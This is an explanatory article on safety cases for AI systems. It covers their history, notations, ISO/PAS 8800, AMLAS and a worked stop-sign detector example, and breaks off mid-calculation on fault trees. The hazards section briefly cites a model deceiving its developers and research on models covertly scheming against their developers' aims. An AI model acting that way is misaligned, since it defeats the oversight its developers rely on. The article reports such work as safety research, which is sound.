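# Safety cases for AI systems and the evidence behind them

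## What is a safety case, and what evidence goes into it?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers in Britain began writing safety cases for nuclear plants in the 1960s and later wrote them for oil platforms, railways, military equipment and cars. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates AI developers' interest in them from 2024. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since written safety cases into their policies for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, also researches them.

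Many writers start from a definition used in British defence procurement. The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023) defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", which must make a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a product, service or system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". A safety case therefore covers one system doing one job in one setting. A brick, for example, is safe in a garden wall but dangerous on a window ledge above a pavement, so studying the brick alone can't establish whether it is safe. Contractors must record the exact configuration of everything they supply and review the safety case whenever that configuration changes. The people who later operate the equipment may write a separate operating safety case if their conditions differ from those the buyers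 assumed.

The Ministry defines "safe" as free from unacceptable or intolerable levels of harm, so every safety case includes a judgement about how much harm people will accept. Reviewers receive a safety case report, which summarises the case at that point, while the case itself continues from the first concept to disposal. Contractors must also use methods that can find counter-evidence, which is evidence that could refute a safety claim, and the report must direct readers to any that they find.

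### From nuclear plants to cars

The practice began after the 1957 fire at the Windscale nuclear site, which led Parliament to pass the Nuclear Installations Act of 1959, revised in 1965. Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016), in *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*, trace the first duty to produce a safety case to the licensing scheme in these Acts, and most histories date the practice from 1965. Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, still works through licences under the 1965 Act, and one licence condition requires an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety. When Britain considered an American reactor design in the 1980s, a public inquiry worked largely from the pre-construction safety case and spent almost two years on it.

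Other industries followed, usually after a disaster of their own. After the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in the North Sea in July 1988, Lord Cullen's inquiry led the authorities to promise regulations requiring offshore operators to prepare safety cases (Barrell, 1992). Cullen thought a safety case should first assure the operators themselves that they had been systematic, and only secondarily satisfy the regulator. On the railways, a fire at King's Cross station in 1987 and a crash at Clapham in 1988 changed how the industry assessed risk, and regulations requiring safety cases came in 1994, as privatisation was splitting the network among many companies. The Ministry of Defence added safety cases to its procurement standard in 1996. Carmakers took up the idea in earnest with ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, and ISO/PAS 8800 has since covered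 AI in road vehicles. The latest sector listed in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) is high-rise housing, after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017.

Safety cases spread because Britain moved from prescriptive rules, where the regulator writes technical requirements and a company shows that it has complied, to goal-based rules, where the regulator sets a goal and the company shows how it has met it. Supporters of the change argued that developers know a fast-moving technology better than any regulator does, and that detailed rules fall behind. That argument understandably appeals to people working on AI. The drawback is that the regulator can no longer work down a checklist and has to judge each company's argument on its merits.

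### Claims, arguments and evidence

Safety cases were in use for decades before a theory of them was developed. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, credit the theory to work in the 1990s at the University of York and at Adelard, a British safety consultancy. Both groups drew on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who had studied how people support a claim in ordinary reasoning. They need facts and a reason why those facts support the claim. Each group developed a way to diagram such reasoning.

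Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* describes a notation with three elements. A claim is a statement that can be assessed as true or false, such as "Unit testing is complete". Evidence is the material that supports the claim, and the argument is the reasoning that connects them. York's Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), now set out in the SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), uses the term "goal" for a claim, "solution" for a pointer to evidence, and "strategy" for an explanation of how a large goal breaks down into smaller ones. GSN also has separate symbols for context, justifications and assumptions, the last of which Adelard describes as propositions that have no support within the argument. Feakins and colleagues cite a 2014 finding that three-quarters of UK military aircraft had a safety case in GSN.

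Rasmus Adler and Michael Kläs of the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering, writing for the German occupational safety body KAN, illustrate the logic with an electrical product. Filled out a little, their example makes a six-line argument:

1. Claim: this drill is safe for experienced users in a dry workshop.
2. Argument: the drill is safe if its design controls every hazard that the engineers identified, and electric shock is one of those hazards.
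3. Smaller claim: the design controls the hazard of electric shock.
4. Assumption: the current in the power cable stays below its rated level.
5. Smaller claim: the cable's insulation is adequate at that level.
6. Evidence: the laboratory's report on the insulation test.

A full case would do the same for flying debris, fire and everything else on the list, which is why some petrochemical safety reports are several hundred pages long.

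The whole argument depends on the assumption about current. If someone plugs the drill into the wrong supply, the drill is no longer safe, even though the laboratory's report is still accurate. Evidence alone therefore establishes very little, and the Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* treats the argument as the link between a document and the goal it should satisfy. Feakins and colleagues find that link missing in a published framework for AI, where a claim that a model poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence. Test scores cannot support such a claim without an argument that the test tasks resemble the attacks people fear, and that a model which fails the tasks would also fail at the attacks.

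### Hazards, risks and how low is low enough

In safety engineering, a hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous event is an event that can cause harm. In an electric drill, the live conductor inside the cable is a hazard, and the insulation splitting under someone's hand is a hazardous event. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, so engineers can lower a risk by making the harm less likely, less severe, or both. Feakins and colleagues suggest that "hazardous event" matches what AI researchers call a threat model, and give the example of a model that deceives its developers about its aims.

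The Ministry of Defence says a contractor should remove a hazard if possible, then try substituting something less dangerous, then engineering controls, and only after those rely on procedures, protective equipment or monitoring. Whatever risk remains is the residual risk, and a named person has to decide whether to accept it. As an AI example, Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and the evaluation firm Apollo Research on scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. A training method cut the rate from over 10% to under 1%, and the developer might accept the remainder as residual risk. But the developer would still need to know how much damage the remaining cases could do, because risk depends on severity as well as frequency.

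In Britain, a company must reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Sujan and colleagues trace this rule to a 1949 court case in which the National Coal Board defended itself over the death of an employee. The case established that an operator must reduce a risk unless the money or effort needed is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A safeguard that costs somewhat more than the harm it would prevent is therefore still required. In practice, the rule applies to a middle band of risks. If a risk is above that band, the operator may not run the system, and risks below it are so small that no further reduction is required.

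British Rail calculated that automatic train protection across the network would cost far more than its benefits justified, and critics objected that this amounted to accepting preventable accidents. For AI, Feakins and colleagues observe that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would seem infinite, and they look to ALARP (reducing risk to "as low as reasonably practicable") to resolve this. It is hard to see how ALARP could. If the harm has no upper limit, no cost of preventing it is grossly disproportionate, so the developer never reaches the point at which it may stop reducing the risk.

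### Verification, validation and safety analysis

The evidence in a safety case comes mainly from three activities. Verification checks that a system meets its stated requirements. Validation checks that a system which meets its requirements is also safe in real use. Safety analysis is systematic reasoning about how harm could arise and what would prevent it.

Suppose a manufacturer requires its bedroom smoke alarm to sound a high-pitched tone of 85 decibels, measured three metres away, within thirty seconds of smoke reaching the sensor. Engineers test a hundred alarms and all of them meet the requirement, so the alarm passes verification. The manufacturer then tries it in real homes at night, where several older people who have lost their hearing at high pitches sleep through it. The alarm fails validation because the requirement was wrong, since an alarm could meet it and still not wake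 the residents.

Safety analysis could have caught the mistake at the design stage. An analyst who asked what might stop a sleeper from waking would have listed a flat battery, a closed door and poor hearing. Poor hearing would have led to a new requirement, perhaps for a lower tone or a vibrating pad under the pillow. The Ministry of Defence expects safety analysis to begin before the design is mature and its results to become further safety requirements. It also expects the contractor to repeat or update the analysis after a redesign.

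The Ministry also separates the other two checks. Contractors must show that each safety requirement has been met, and separately that the requirements are correct and complete and fully address the hazards behind them. The separation is not absolute. The Ministry usually prefers tests to show that a design meets a requirement, but for a very rare failure, analysis of the parts' known failure rates may be the only practical proof.

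### Why machine learning strains the pattern

A safety case works best when people have written down what a system should do and built it to match. The Ministry of Defence asks contractors to trace every safety requirement back to the hazard or rule it came from, and normally forward into the finished product. In a conventional braking system, for example, a reviewer can find and read the code that implements the requirement to brake for an obstacle within a certain distance.

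Nobody can write a complete rule for which patterns of pixels show a pedestrian, given umbrellas, wheelchairs and children half hidden behind parked vans. A developer using machine learning instead collects and labels images, and a training procedure adjusts millions of numbers until the detector's outputs match the labels. "Detect pedestrians" is too vague to serve as a specification for this detector. The developer can replace it with something testable, such as finding 99% of the pedestrians in a set of test images, but the result is a useful guide to performance on the road only if those images resemble what the detector will see there. Verification therefore depends on a question about real use, which normally belongs to validation.

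Reading the system does not help much either, because the trained numbers contain no line that a reviewer can identify as the rule for umbrellas. Formal methods, which prove mathematically that a program meets its specification, offer little immediate help. Feakins and colleagues expect them to struggle with large general-purpose networks, since people have long doubted that they are practical even for more modest software. A proof also needs a specification, which the developer lacks.

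Engineers have traditionally looked for parts that fail, such as a worn cable or a stuck valve. But a detector may also miss a person in an unusual coat when every part works, because of a shortfall in what it can do, called a functional insufficiency. The Ministry warns that autonomous systems may behave unexpectedly because of how they are designed, so analysts have to work out whether unexpected behaviour comes from the design or is counter-evidence. Retraining makes testing harder because it may change behaviour anywhere, whereas a programmer who edits one function can often say which tests to repeat.

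The Ministry still requires contractors to show that a system meets each requirement, but where they cannot trace a requirement into a learned component, they must supply some other argument that the system meets it. Adler and Kläs go further and recommend safety cases for AI because the technology has so little track record. A safety case is flexible enough to fit an unfamiliar system, and its written assumptions give operators something to monitor once the system is in use. These are fair reasons to write a safety case, but writing one does not supply the missing evidence.

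A safety case is harder to make for a general-purpose model than for the pedestrian detector, which has a known job. The developer of a frontier model releases it without knowing every product it will end up in, so the "given application" and "given environment" of the Ministry's definition are largely unspecified. Habli and colleagues describe how work on frontier models has responded by arguing about capabilities in isolation from any particular deployment: whether the model poses a dangerous threat to society, and whether people can control it.

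## How are the reports assembled into one argument?

The structure of a safety case is easiest to see for a component with one known job, and carmakers have a specification for that situation. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), better known as ISO/PAS 8800, covers safety-related electronics that use AI in mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds. It deals mainly with machine learning.

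ISO/PAS 8800 builds on two older standards. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a short circuit or a software bug, and ISO 21448 deals with functional insufficiencies in systems that must sense their surroundings. Some AI components need only one of the two. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), for instance, combines ISO/PAS 8800 with only ISO 26262 for a model that estimates a battery's charge, because the model uses no complex sensors.

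### Why each project writes its own argument

ISO decided that nobody could write a table of pass marks for AI in vehicles, such as the percentage of pedestrians that a detector must find. AI has too many uses there, and the technology changes too fast, for a single set of detailed requirements to reduce the residual risk to an acceptable level everywhere. Each project therefore has to argue its own case, and two carmakers can choose different pass marks for the same function.

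Clause 8 of the specification covers this argument, and clauses 9 to 14 supply the material for it. Each of those clauses ends with a list of work products, which are the documents and other results that a development step must deliver. Clause 9 produces the safety requirements for the AI system, a definition of the inputs it must handle and a record of its known insufficiencies, which become the claims and their limits. Clauses 10 and 11 cover the design and the data, and their work products support the claim that the developers built the system in a way that could meet the requirements. Clause 12 produces the verification and validation reports. Under clause 13, analysts look for causes of error that the requirements and tests may have missed. Clause 14 covers monitoring, retraining and regular re-evaluation of the argument once the vehicle is on the road.

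*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes the process as a loop that begins with the argument and the requirements, before anyone collects data. By starting there, the team can see which claims have no report behind them and therefore what evidence it still has to gather.

ISO/PAS 8800 does not cover hazard analysis, which ISO leaves to the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that the specification therefore assumes someone has already done the hardest step, turning an acceptable level of risk for the vehicle into error rates for the AI component. The paper found that nobody had done this for Level 3 systems, which drive themselves in some conditions and call on a human to take over in others.

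### The six stages of AMLAS

The University of York published a method for the same job almost four years earlier, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021). It divides the work into six stages and gives each a ready-made argument pattern in Goal Structuring Notation, York's way of diagramming claims and evidence. Developers fill in the pattern with their own claims and reports. The table lists the stages beside the nearest clauses of ISO/PAS 8800.

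| AMLAS stage | Nearest clauses | Main reports | Claim they support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | 9 | Component's safety requirements, description of its environment | The component is safe enough where it will operate |
| 2. Requirements | 9 | Machine learning requirements, results of validating them | The requirements on the model capture those on the component |
| 3. Data | 11 | Data requirements and their justification, generation log, validation results | The data are good enough to train and test the model |
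| 4. Learning | 10 | Development log, internal test results | The developers chose and trained the model soundly |
| 5. Verification | 12 | Verification results and log | The model meets its requirements on data new to it |
| 6. Deployment | 12 and 14 | Integration test results, log of erroneous behaviour | The component still meets its requirements inside the system |

AMLAS applies to a wider range of uses than the ISO specification, including hospitals and aircraft as well as cars, but it concentrates on a narrower range of models, those that learn from labelled examples before release. Developers analyse the model's possible failures during stage 2, rather than in a separate safety analysis stage, and report any new ones to the engineers of the wider system.

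Stage 3 calls for three separate datasets. Developers train candidate models on the development data and compare them on the internal test data. A different team assembles verification data intended to break the model and keeps that data hidden from the developers. If developers could see an image that the model got wrong, they could adjust the model to handle that image without fixing the wider weakness.

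The AMLAS argument starts with the explicit assumption that the system's engineers gave the component the right safety requirements. Evidence for this belongs in the safety case for the whole system. ISO/PAS 8800 starts with the same assumption, so both are vulnerable in the same way if it is wrong.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the method to a pedestrian emergency braking system and gives the number of artefacts (documents, datasets and other results) as 34, which is a lot for one component. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) criticises the method for concentrating on development. This criticism is mostly fair because, although Stage 6 includes a claim about safety in operation, Hawkins and colleagues refer readers elsewhere for much of the evidence.

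### A stop-sign detector, from the road to the data

Richard Hawkins, the first author of AMLAS, also wrote a worked example of the ISO specification for BSI, the British standards body. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) follows a road-sign detector in a self-driving car. A camera sends images to a pre-processing step, which can reject any that are too dark or noisy. The detector then draws a box around each sign and names its type. A database combines these results with other information about the surroundings, and a decision component uses the database to choose when to brake.

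The reasoning begins with the vehicle. Engineers decide how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles, although Hawkins does not give a figure. Dividing by the number of stop signs on a typical 1,000 miles gives the permitted chance of missing any one sign. The car sees each sign in many video frames, so the engineers also need to know how many frames the decision component requires before it acts. Finally they work out how far away the car must see the sign to stop comfortably, given its top speed and its worst braking performance. The analysis leads to three safety requirements:

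- SR1: the detector must find stop signs on the car's planned path, in the right place, in 95% of the frames where a sign is within 80 metres.
- SR2: the detector must not report a stop sign where there is none. The requirement includes a figure of 99% per frame, which probably means that at least 99% of frames without a sign must produce no false report.
- SR3: the detector must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

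These figures make sense only when considered with the rest of the car. On the likely reading of SR2, a camera taking ten frames a second could produce a false stop sign detection every ten seconds and still comply, so the decision component has to wait until a sign is detected in several frames.

SR1 also depends on how errors are distributed across frames. Suppose the car stops if the detector finds a sign in at least three of five frames. If misses were independent, a car whose detector was right in 95% of frames would drive past about one stop sign in 860. But a branch that hides a sign in one frame will probably hide it in the next. In the worst case, misses come in groups of three, the fewest that keep the car from stopping, and it drives past one sign in twelve. Both detectors meet SR1, so whoever derives it from the permitted number of missed signs has to justify an assumption about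 how errors cluster.

The next step turns the three requirements into something that developers can measure on a set of images. Hawkins chooses mean average precision. A detector gives each box a confidence score, and the developers decide how high a score must be to count. Lowering the bar raises recall, which is the share of real signs that the detector finds, but it usually lowers precision, which is the share of its detections that are real. Average precision combines the two as the area under a curve:

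AP = ∫₀¹ p(r) dr

Here p(r) is the precision at recall r, taken to be zero at any recall the detector cannot reach. The "mean" is an average over types of sign. A detection counts as real only if its box overlaps the true box enough, and the usual measure is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

Hawkins then sets two machine learning requirements. MLR1 is a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs. MLR2 requires the detector to meet the same threshold across four levels each of rain and fog, four glare settings, three ambient light settings, signs up to 50% hidden, and signs with minor or severe damage.

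Five data requirements follow. The images must resemble those from the car's own camera (DR1) and show signs found on British roads (DR2). Each box must contain the whole sign, even where something hides part of it (DR3). The dataset must have the same number of examples of every sign in the British regulations (DR4) and include examples of every workable combination of the listed conditions (DR5).

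The data consists of about 52,000 images from Germany showing 43 types of sign, and the team sets aside a fifth of each type for internal testing. The team then checks the data against each requirement and repairs what it can. It removes signs that do not exist in Britain, merges several rare wildlife warnings into one type, and discards surplus speed limit signs. Few images show heavy rain, so the team adds synthetic images, using simple formulas to draw fog and generative AI to draw rain and glare.

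Hawkins starts from a YOLO network, a common kind of object detector, that had already been trained to recognise objects for a self-driving truck. The team trains many candidate models and keeps those that meet MLR1 and MLR2 on the internal test data. It then selects one with the best trade-off between missed signs and false detections, and records the reasons in a development log.

People who did not work on the development assemble the verification set. They add images from the extremes of the listed conditions and images of combinations that human drivers find hard, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light. The example reports only one result, from a test in artificial haze. The chosen model keeps a mean average precision of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

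### The argument written out

Hawkins presents the argument as a series of diagrams. As a list, with some details filled in from AMLAS, it runs as follows.

1. Claim: the detector meets SR1, SR2 and SR3 throughout its operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which it is meant to work. Report: the definition of the input space.
   - Assumption: the vehicle's engineers set SR1, SR2 and SR3 correctly. Report: none here, since the evidence belongs in the vehicle's safety case.
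   - Claim: a model that meets MLR1 and MLR2 will meet SR1, SR2 and SR3. Report: the validation results for the machine learning requirements.
   - Claim: the trained model meets MLR1 and MLR2.
     - Claim: its mean average precision is at least 0.90 on images new to it. Report: the verification report.
     - Claim: it stays at 0.90 or above in the listed conditions. Report: the verification report, including the haze test.
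     - Claim: the verifiers worked independently of the developers. Report: the verification log.
   - Claim: the data are good enough to train and test the model.
     - Claim: DR1 to DR5 are the right requirements. Report: the data requirements and their justification.
     - Claim: the datasets meet DR1 to DR5. Reports: the data generation log and the data validation results.
   - Claim: the developers chose and trained the model soundly. Reports: the development log and the internal test results.
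   - Claim: the detector still meets SR1, SR2 and SR3 once it is in the car. Reports: the integration test results and the validation report.

An engineer can follow this list in both directions. If the model fails in heavy rain, the engineer can trace the failure up through MLR2 and SR1 to the danger of driving through a junction, and down through DR5 to the shortage of rainy images. Engineers call this traceability. They use it to find which evidence to recheck after a change, and reviewers can use it to test each step.

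### Testing the links

Meeting MLR1 does not guarantee meeting SR1. A detector could find 90% of stop signs with no false detections and never find the others, however low the developers set its detection threshold. Its average precision would be exactly 0.90, so it would meet MLR1, but it would miss 10% of signs where SR1 allows 5%. A second detector could find every sign, with one false detection for every nine real ones at every threshold. It would also score 0.90 and would satisfy the 95% figure in SR1, but it might break SR2. A score of 0.90 guarantees only that the detector can find 90% of signs at its lowest threshold, possibly with a great many false detections.

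Precision is also the wrong measure for SR2, which limits false reports per frame. A test set full of stop signs produces many correct detections, so a few false ones barely lower the precision. On an ordinary drive, where most frames contain no stop sign, the same detector could repeatedly make the car brake for signs that aren't there.

Hawkins says that developers must justify the 0.90 threshold against all three safety requirements, but the example does not include that justification. AMLAS warns against relying on a single measure because a system can pass and still behave in unintended ways. The obvious fix is to set separate limits on missed signs and false reports, at the confidence setting the car will use.

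The argument has a similar gap between the boxes and SR3. Hawkins proposes to show that a box with too little overlap also breaks the 1.2-metre limit. The safety argument needs the converse, that any sign placed more than 1.2 metres out fails the overlap test. Suppose a stop sign at 80 metres is nine pixels across and the detector draws a box of ten pixels. The overlap is 81%, which would pass many benchmarks. But if the car estimated distance from the size of the box alone, it would place the sign at 72 metres, eight metres too close. Another sensor could correct the error, but then the argument would need a claim about that sensor.

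The German images only partly support a British claim. Stop signs in both countries are red octagons with the word STOP, so pictures of the sign itself should transfer fairly well. The surroundings differ because British cars drive on the left, past different shopfronts, hedges and advertising boards, any of which might trigger a false detection. Even with foreign signs removed, the data still lacks the British signs that Germany doesn't have, and DR4 requires equal numbers of every sign in the British regulations. York's guidance is stricter than the example here. Hawkins and colleagues say that developers who use American hospital data for a British system should state how patients, policies and equipment differ and what effect the differences have.

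There is a smaller doubt about the camera. Hawkins reports that the German camera had the same resolution as the car's and comparable performance. But a note to DR1 also calls for images that reflect where the camera sits on the vehicle, and the example does not address this.

DR5 is probably impossible to meet in full. The listed conditions allow 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. Some of these combinations will never occur, but covering them all for 43 types of sign would take more than 74,000 images, and the whole dataset has 52,000. AMLAS concedes that most practical systems cannot achieve complete coverage, and tells developers to record the missing combinations and explain why the system is safe despite the gaps. That explanation would have to become another claim in the argument.

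The haze test comes from a method called DeepCert. Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, simulate haze by blending each pixel with a fog colour:

new pixel = (1 − ε) × old pixel + ε × fog colour

At ε = 0.5 the picture is half original and half fog, and at ε = 1 it is a single flat colour. The formula spreads the haze evenly, whereas real fog hides a sign at 80 metres far more than one at ten. Passing at one level does not prove that a model passes at every lower level. A formal proof can show this, but in the road-sign study Paterson and colleagues used formal proof only for their two smallest networks, on 30 images, where the results agreed with the tests.

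The argument has no evidence that the detector is safe when ε is above 0.5. MLR2 includes "high" fog, but Hawkins does not say what value of ε that is. If it is more than 0.5, the detector fails MLR2, and the claim at the top of the list is false as it stands. Hawkins suggests further data or design measures, or a new agreement with the vehicle's engineers to operate the system only up to a certain level of fog. Under such an agreement, the car must recognise when the fog is too thick and respond safely, and both abilities need evidence of their own.

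A reviewer would also want to know where the haze result came from. Hawkins calls the chosen detector "Model 3b", and Paterson and colleagues used the label 3B for a network that classified German speed-limit signs in pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. If the result comes from that network, it shows how accurately a small classifier named speed limits, not how well a YOLO detector finds stop signs in a street. Borrowing the result would be harmless in a teaching example, but in a real safety case it would leave the claim unsupported.

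Several reports are missing. Hawkins lists a validation report among the work products but does not show one, so nobody has yet checked the detector in a car. The example also leaves out the safety analysis of clause 13 and the monitoring of clause 14, and it assumes that other work has dealt with hardware faults. There are no verification results for rain, glare or damaged signs. Hawkins says the tests should show that the detector copes with fog at least as well as a competent human driver, but the tests don't include a human driver.

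The Hawkins document acknowledges that it leaves aside some of the specification's requirements and illustrates only one iteration of a process that a real project would repeat many times, revising earlier reports as later ones exposed problems. Most of the gaps above are ones the team would look for in a second iteration. But the team could have found the mismatch between MLR1 and SR1 before collecting any images, by comparing the definition of average precision with the safety requirement.

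### From one component to a whole system

An argument about a car's sign detector doesn't show whether the whole car is safe. Habli and colleagues, a York group that includes Hawkins, propose the BIG argument to connect safety arguments about components with those about the whole system. BIG stands for balanced (weighing safety against other ethical concerns), integrated (joining social and technical reasoning) and grounded (keeping to established safety practice).

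The top level is an ethical argument that the benefits, the remaining risks and any limits on people's autonomy are distributed fairly among everyone affected. Part of this is that the developers must rule out arrangements in which some people carry the risk without benefiting. For a self-driving car, that would mean considering pedestrians who never ride in one. The second level is an argument about the whole system, which must stay safe both inside its intended conditions and when it strays outside them. The fog sensor and the fallback that the stop-sign detector lacked would belong here. AMLAS supplies the third level for a model with a specific purpose, and a separate branch covers general-purpose models.

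AMLAS takes a component's requirements as given, so the argument about the whole system has to justify them, including their numbers. In one of the group's examples, a satellite looks for wildfires and alerts the emergency services. False alerts could send crews to the wrong place, so the engineers limit them to 52 a month, the average of an existing alert service. A reviewer can dispute whether that service is good enough, but can't assess Hawkins's number of missed stop signs because it is unstated.

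In a medical example, a team changed how a model was trained to reduce a specific hazard. The model recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and learns from a score that rewards good decisions. One of the drugs raises blood pressure, and a sudden change in its dose can seriously harm the patient. The model initially recommended large, sudden changes in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians treating the same patients. After the team gave the model information about relative changes in dose, added a penalty for large ones and retrained it, the rate fell to 8%. Because the hazard, the penalty and the measurement all concern sudden dose changes, a reviewer can see both the improvement and the residual risk, which is still more than twice the clinicians' rate.

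The BIG argument remains mostly a plan. Habli and colleagues illustrate its levels with different systems, including a robot that helps people dress, the satellite and the sepsis model, so no single example covers every level, from the ethical claims down to the data. They themselves call for case studies.

Language models will make such case studies harder. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) sketches an argument for a vehicle that uses one, focusing on the danger that a slow answer delays the steering. It finds the remedies in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete for this purpose. A carmaker may also be responsible for a model whose inner workings only the supplier can examine, and it then could not obtain a development log like the one for the stop-sign detector.

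Reusable templates are another way to extend the pattern. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 112 studies and found recurring weaknesses. Many authors claimed that a system was no worse than some baseline without establishing how safe the baseline was. Many did not say how independent, recent or complete their evidence was. At most a tenth of the studies connected their claims to monitoring after release. The templates therefore require developers to specify the comparison or threshold they rely on, so Hawkins's unspecified "competent human driver" would not be acceptable. Developers must also set standards for the evidence and list the events that would oblige them to check a claim again.

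Lee and colleagues offer four patterns for recurring problems. One is for systems whose abilities and dangers are discovered only in testing, and another is for decisions that depend on several numerical thresholds. A third is for systems that keep changing, and would suit a stop-sign detector retrained on British images. Its main claim is that the system remains acceptably safe after the update, based on change-control records, a comparison with the old version and continuing measurements on the road. Developers would need to take care with the comparison, because a result of "no statistically significant degradation" is acceptable under the pattern, and a small test can easily miss a real decline.

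The fourth pattern is for tasks with no agreed right answer. Lee and colleagues test it on a system that scores bids for government contracts. Two people normally score each bid, but in the trial OpenAI's language model GPT-4o replaced one of them. They claim that the new arrangement is at least as safe, fair and reliable as the old one. On 200 synthetic bids, pairs of human reviewers were inconsistent 3.0% of the time and pairs of one human and the model 2.8% of the time, both under a limit of 5%.

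The template makes it easy to follow this argument and find its weaknesses. If the percentages count bids, the difference between the two arrangements is less than half a bid. Two reviewers can agree and both be wrong, so consistency is weak evidence of fairness. Because inconsistency between human pairs is already 3.0%, a 5% limit would let it rise by two-thirds.

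## What does safety analysis add that testing cannot?

Engineers can only test for problems they have thought of, and safety analysis is how they draw up the list. The stop-sign team tested its detector in haze because one of its requirements mentions fog. If nobody had listed fog, the detector could have passed every test, and the car would still have driven through junctions in fog without stopping.

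Testing takes too long when failures must be very rare. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) puts the usual target for critical computer systems at less than one failure in a billion demands, and considers testing insufficient to show that a system meets it. Engineers also need to understand how the system works, what its hazards are and how the design deals with them.

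### What a safety analysis report contains

A safety analysis report lists the hazards, the possible causes of each, the measures against those causes and the residual risk. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* works through an example for a car that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways:

- Hazard: the software wrongly places the car on a motorway when it is on an ordinary road nearby. It offers hands-off driving, the driver accepts, and the car may leave its lane and hit something.
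- Cause: a weakness that the model's training left behind.
- Measures: the car combines GPS, camera and radar, and at least five times a second it computes a confidence score for being on a permitted road. If the score falls below 0.80, the system must alert the driver and start slowing the car within 100 milliseconds.
- Residual risk: the team compares the remaining danger with a limit, such as one undesired event per million kilometres.

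Nothing in this car is broken. ISO 26262, the standard for malfunctions, gives the event its lowest rating, which calls for no special safety measures. ISO 21448, the standard for functional insufficiencies, requires a further assessment because the crash could cause severe injuries and drivers could not always prevent it. A team that used only ISO 26262 would have missed this requirement.

The weakness in the model is harmless on a country lane far from any motorway but becomes dangerous on a road that looks like a motorway and runs beside one. Engineers call such a circumstance a triggering condition, and analysts have to find the weakness and the condition together. For the stop-sign detector, the weakness might be too few training images of backlit signs, and the triggering condition a low sun behind the sign.

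The team does safety analysis twice, first to derive requirements such as the 0.80 threshold and again when tests fail. ISO/PAS 8800 has a separate heading for analysis based on test results. A failed test shows that the detector missed a sign, and the analysts must then work out why and decide whether to change the data, the design or the requirement. In the motorway example, if tests reveal too many undesired events, the team might raise the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85. That would also cause more sudden handovers to the driver, which the analysts would need to examine as a new hazard.

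Analysts would also question one requirement in the motorway example, which sets two very different error limits. The software must judge the road correctly at least 99% of the time and make no more than one error in ten hours. At five judgements a second, it would make 180,000 judgements in ten hours, so a 1% error rate would allow 1,800 errors. The paper offers its figures only as a proof of concept, but a real team would have to decide which limit it meant.

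### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis, or FMEA, starts with the parts of a system and works up to the harm. Engineers have used it since the 1940s. They usually proceed as follows:

1. List the parts of the system, or the steps of a process.
2. For each one, list the ways it could fail.
3. Work out what each failure would do to the whole system.
4. Look for the causes.
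5. Rate the failures by severity and likelihood, and choose measures for the worst ones first.

This works well for a camera cable, which can snap or come loose. It works less well inside a neural network, because its millions of trained numbers have no individual failures that an engineer could name. Analysts can instead treat the whole network as one part and list the ways its output could be wrong. For the stop-sign detector, the start of such a list might look like this:

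| Wrong output | Effect | Possible cause | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sign reported | Car drives through the junction | Few training images with low sun | Collect more; check against a map |
| Sign reported where there is none | Car brakes and the one behind hits it | Red advertising board | Add such boards to the training data |
| Sign placed too far away | Car brakes too late | Box drawn too small | Compare with another sensor |
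| Correct sign reported late | Car brakes too late | Overloaded processor | Set a time limit |

The detector's three safety requirements cover missed signs, false signs and position, but, as the last row shows, none of them limits how long the detector may take. It could meet all three and still report the sign too late for the car to stop.

FMEA takes a long time on a large system. Analysts also consider failures one at a time, so they may miss harm that occurs only when two happen together.

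### Fault trees and common causes

To build a fault tree, analysts write the unwanted event at the top and ask what could directly cause it. They join the causes with an OR gate if any one of them would be enough, or an AND gate if all of them must occur together. They repeat this for each cause until they reach events they can measure or prevent, then combine the probabilities of those events up the tree to estimate the probability of the unwanted event.

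Suppose a car has two stop-sign detectors, each with its own camera, and each misses 1% of signs. The car drives past a sign only if both detectors miss it, so the fault tree joins the two misses with an AND gate. If the misses are independent, the probability that both detectors miss a sign is 1% × 1% = 0.01%.

Now suppose that 10% of each detector's misses have a cause that also defeats the other one, such as mud thrown over both cameras. The top of the tree becomes an OR gate with two branches:

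- A shared cause defeats both detectors: 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001.
- Both detectors miss the sign for separate reasons: 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081.

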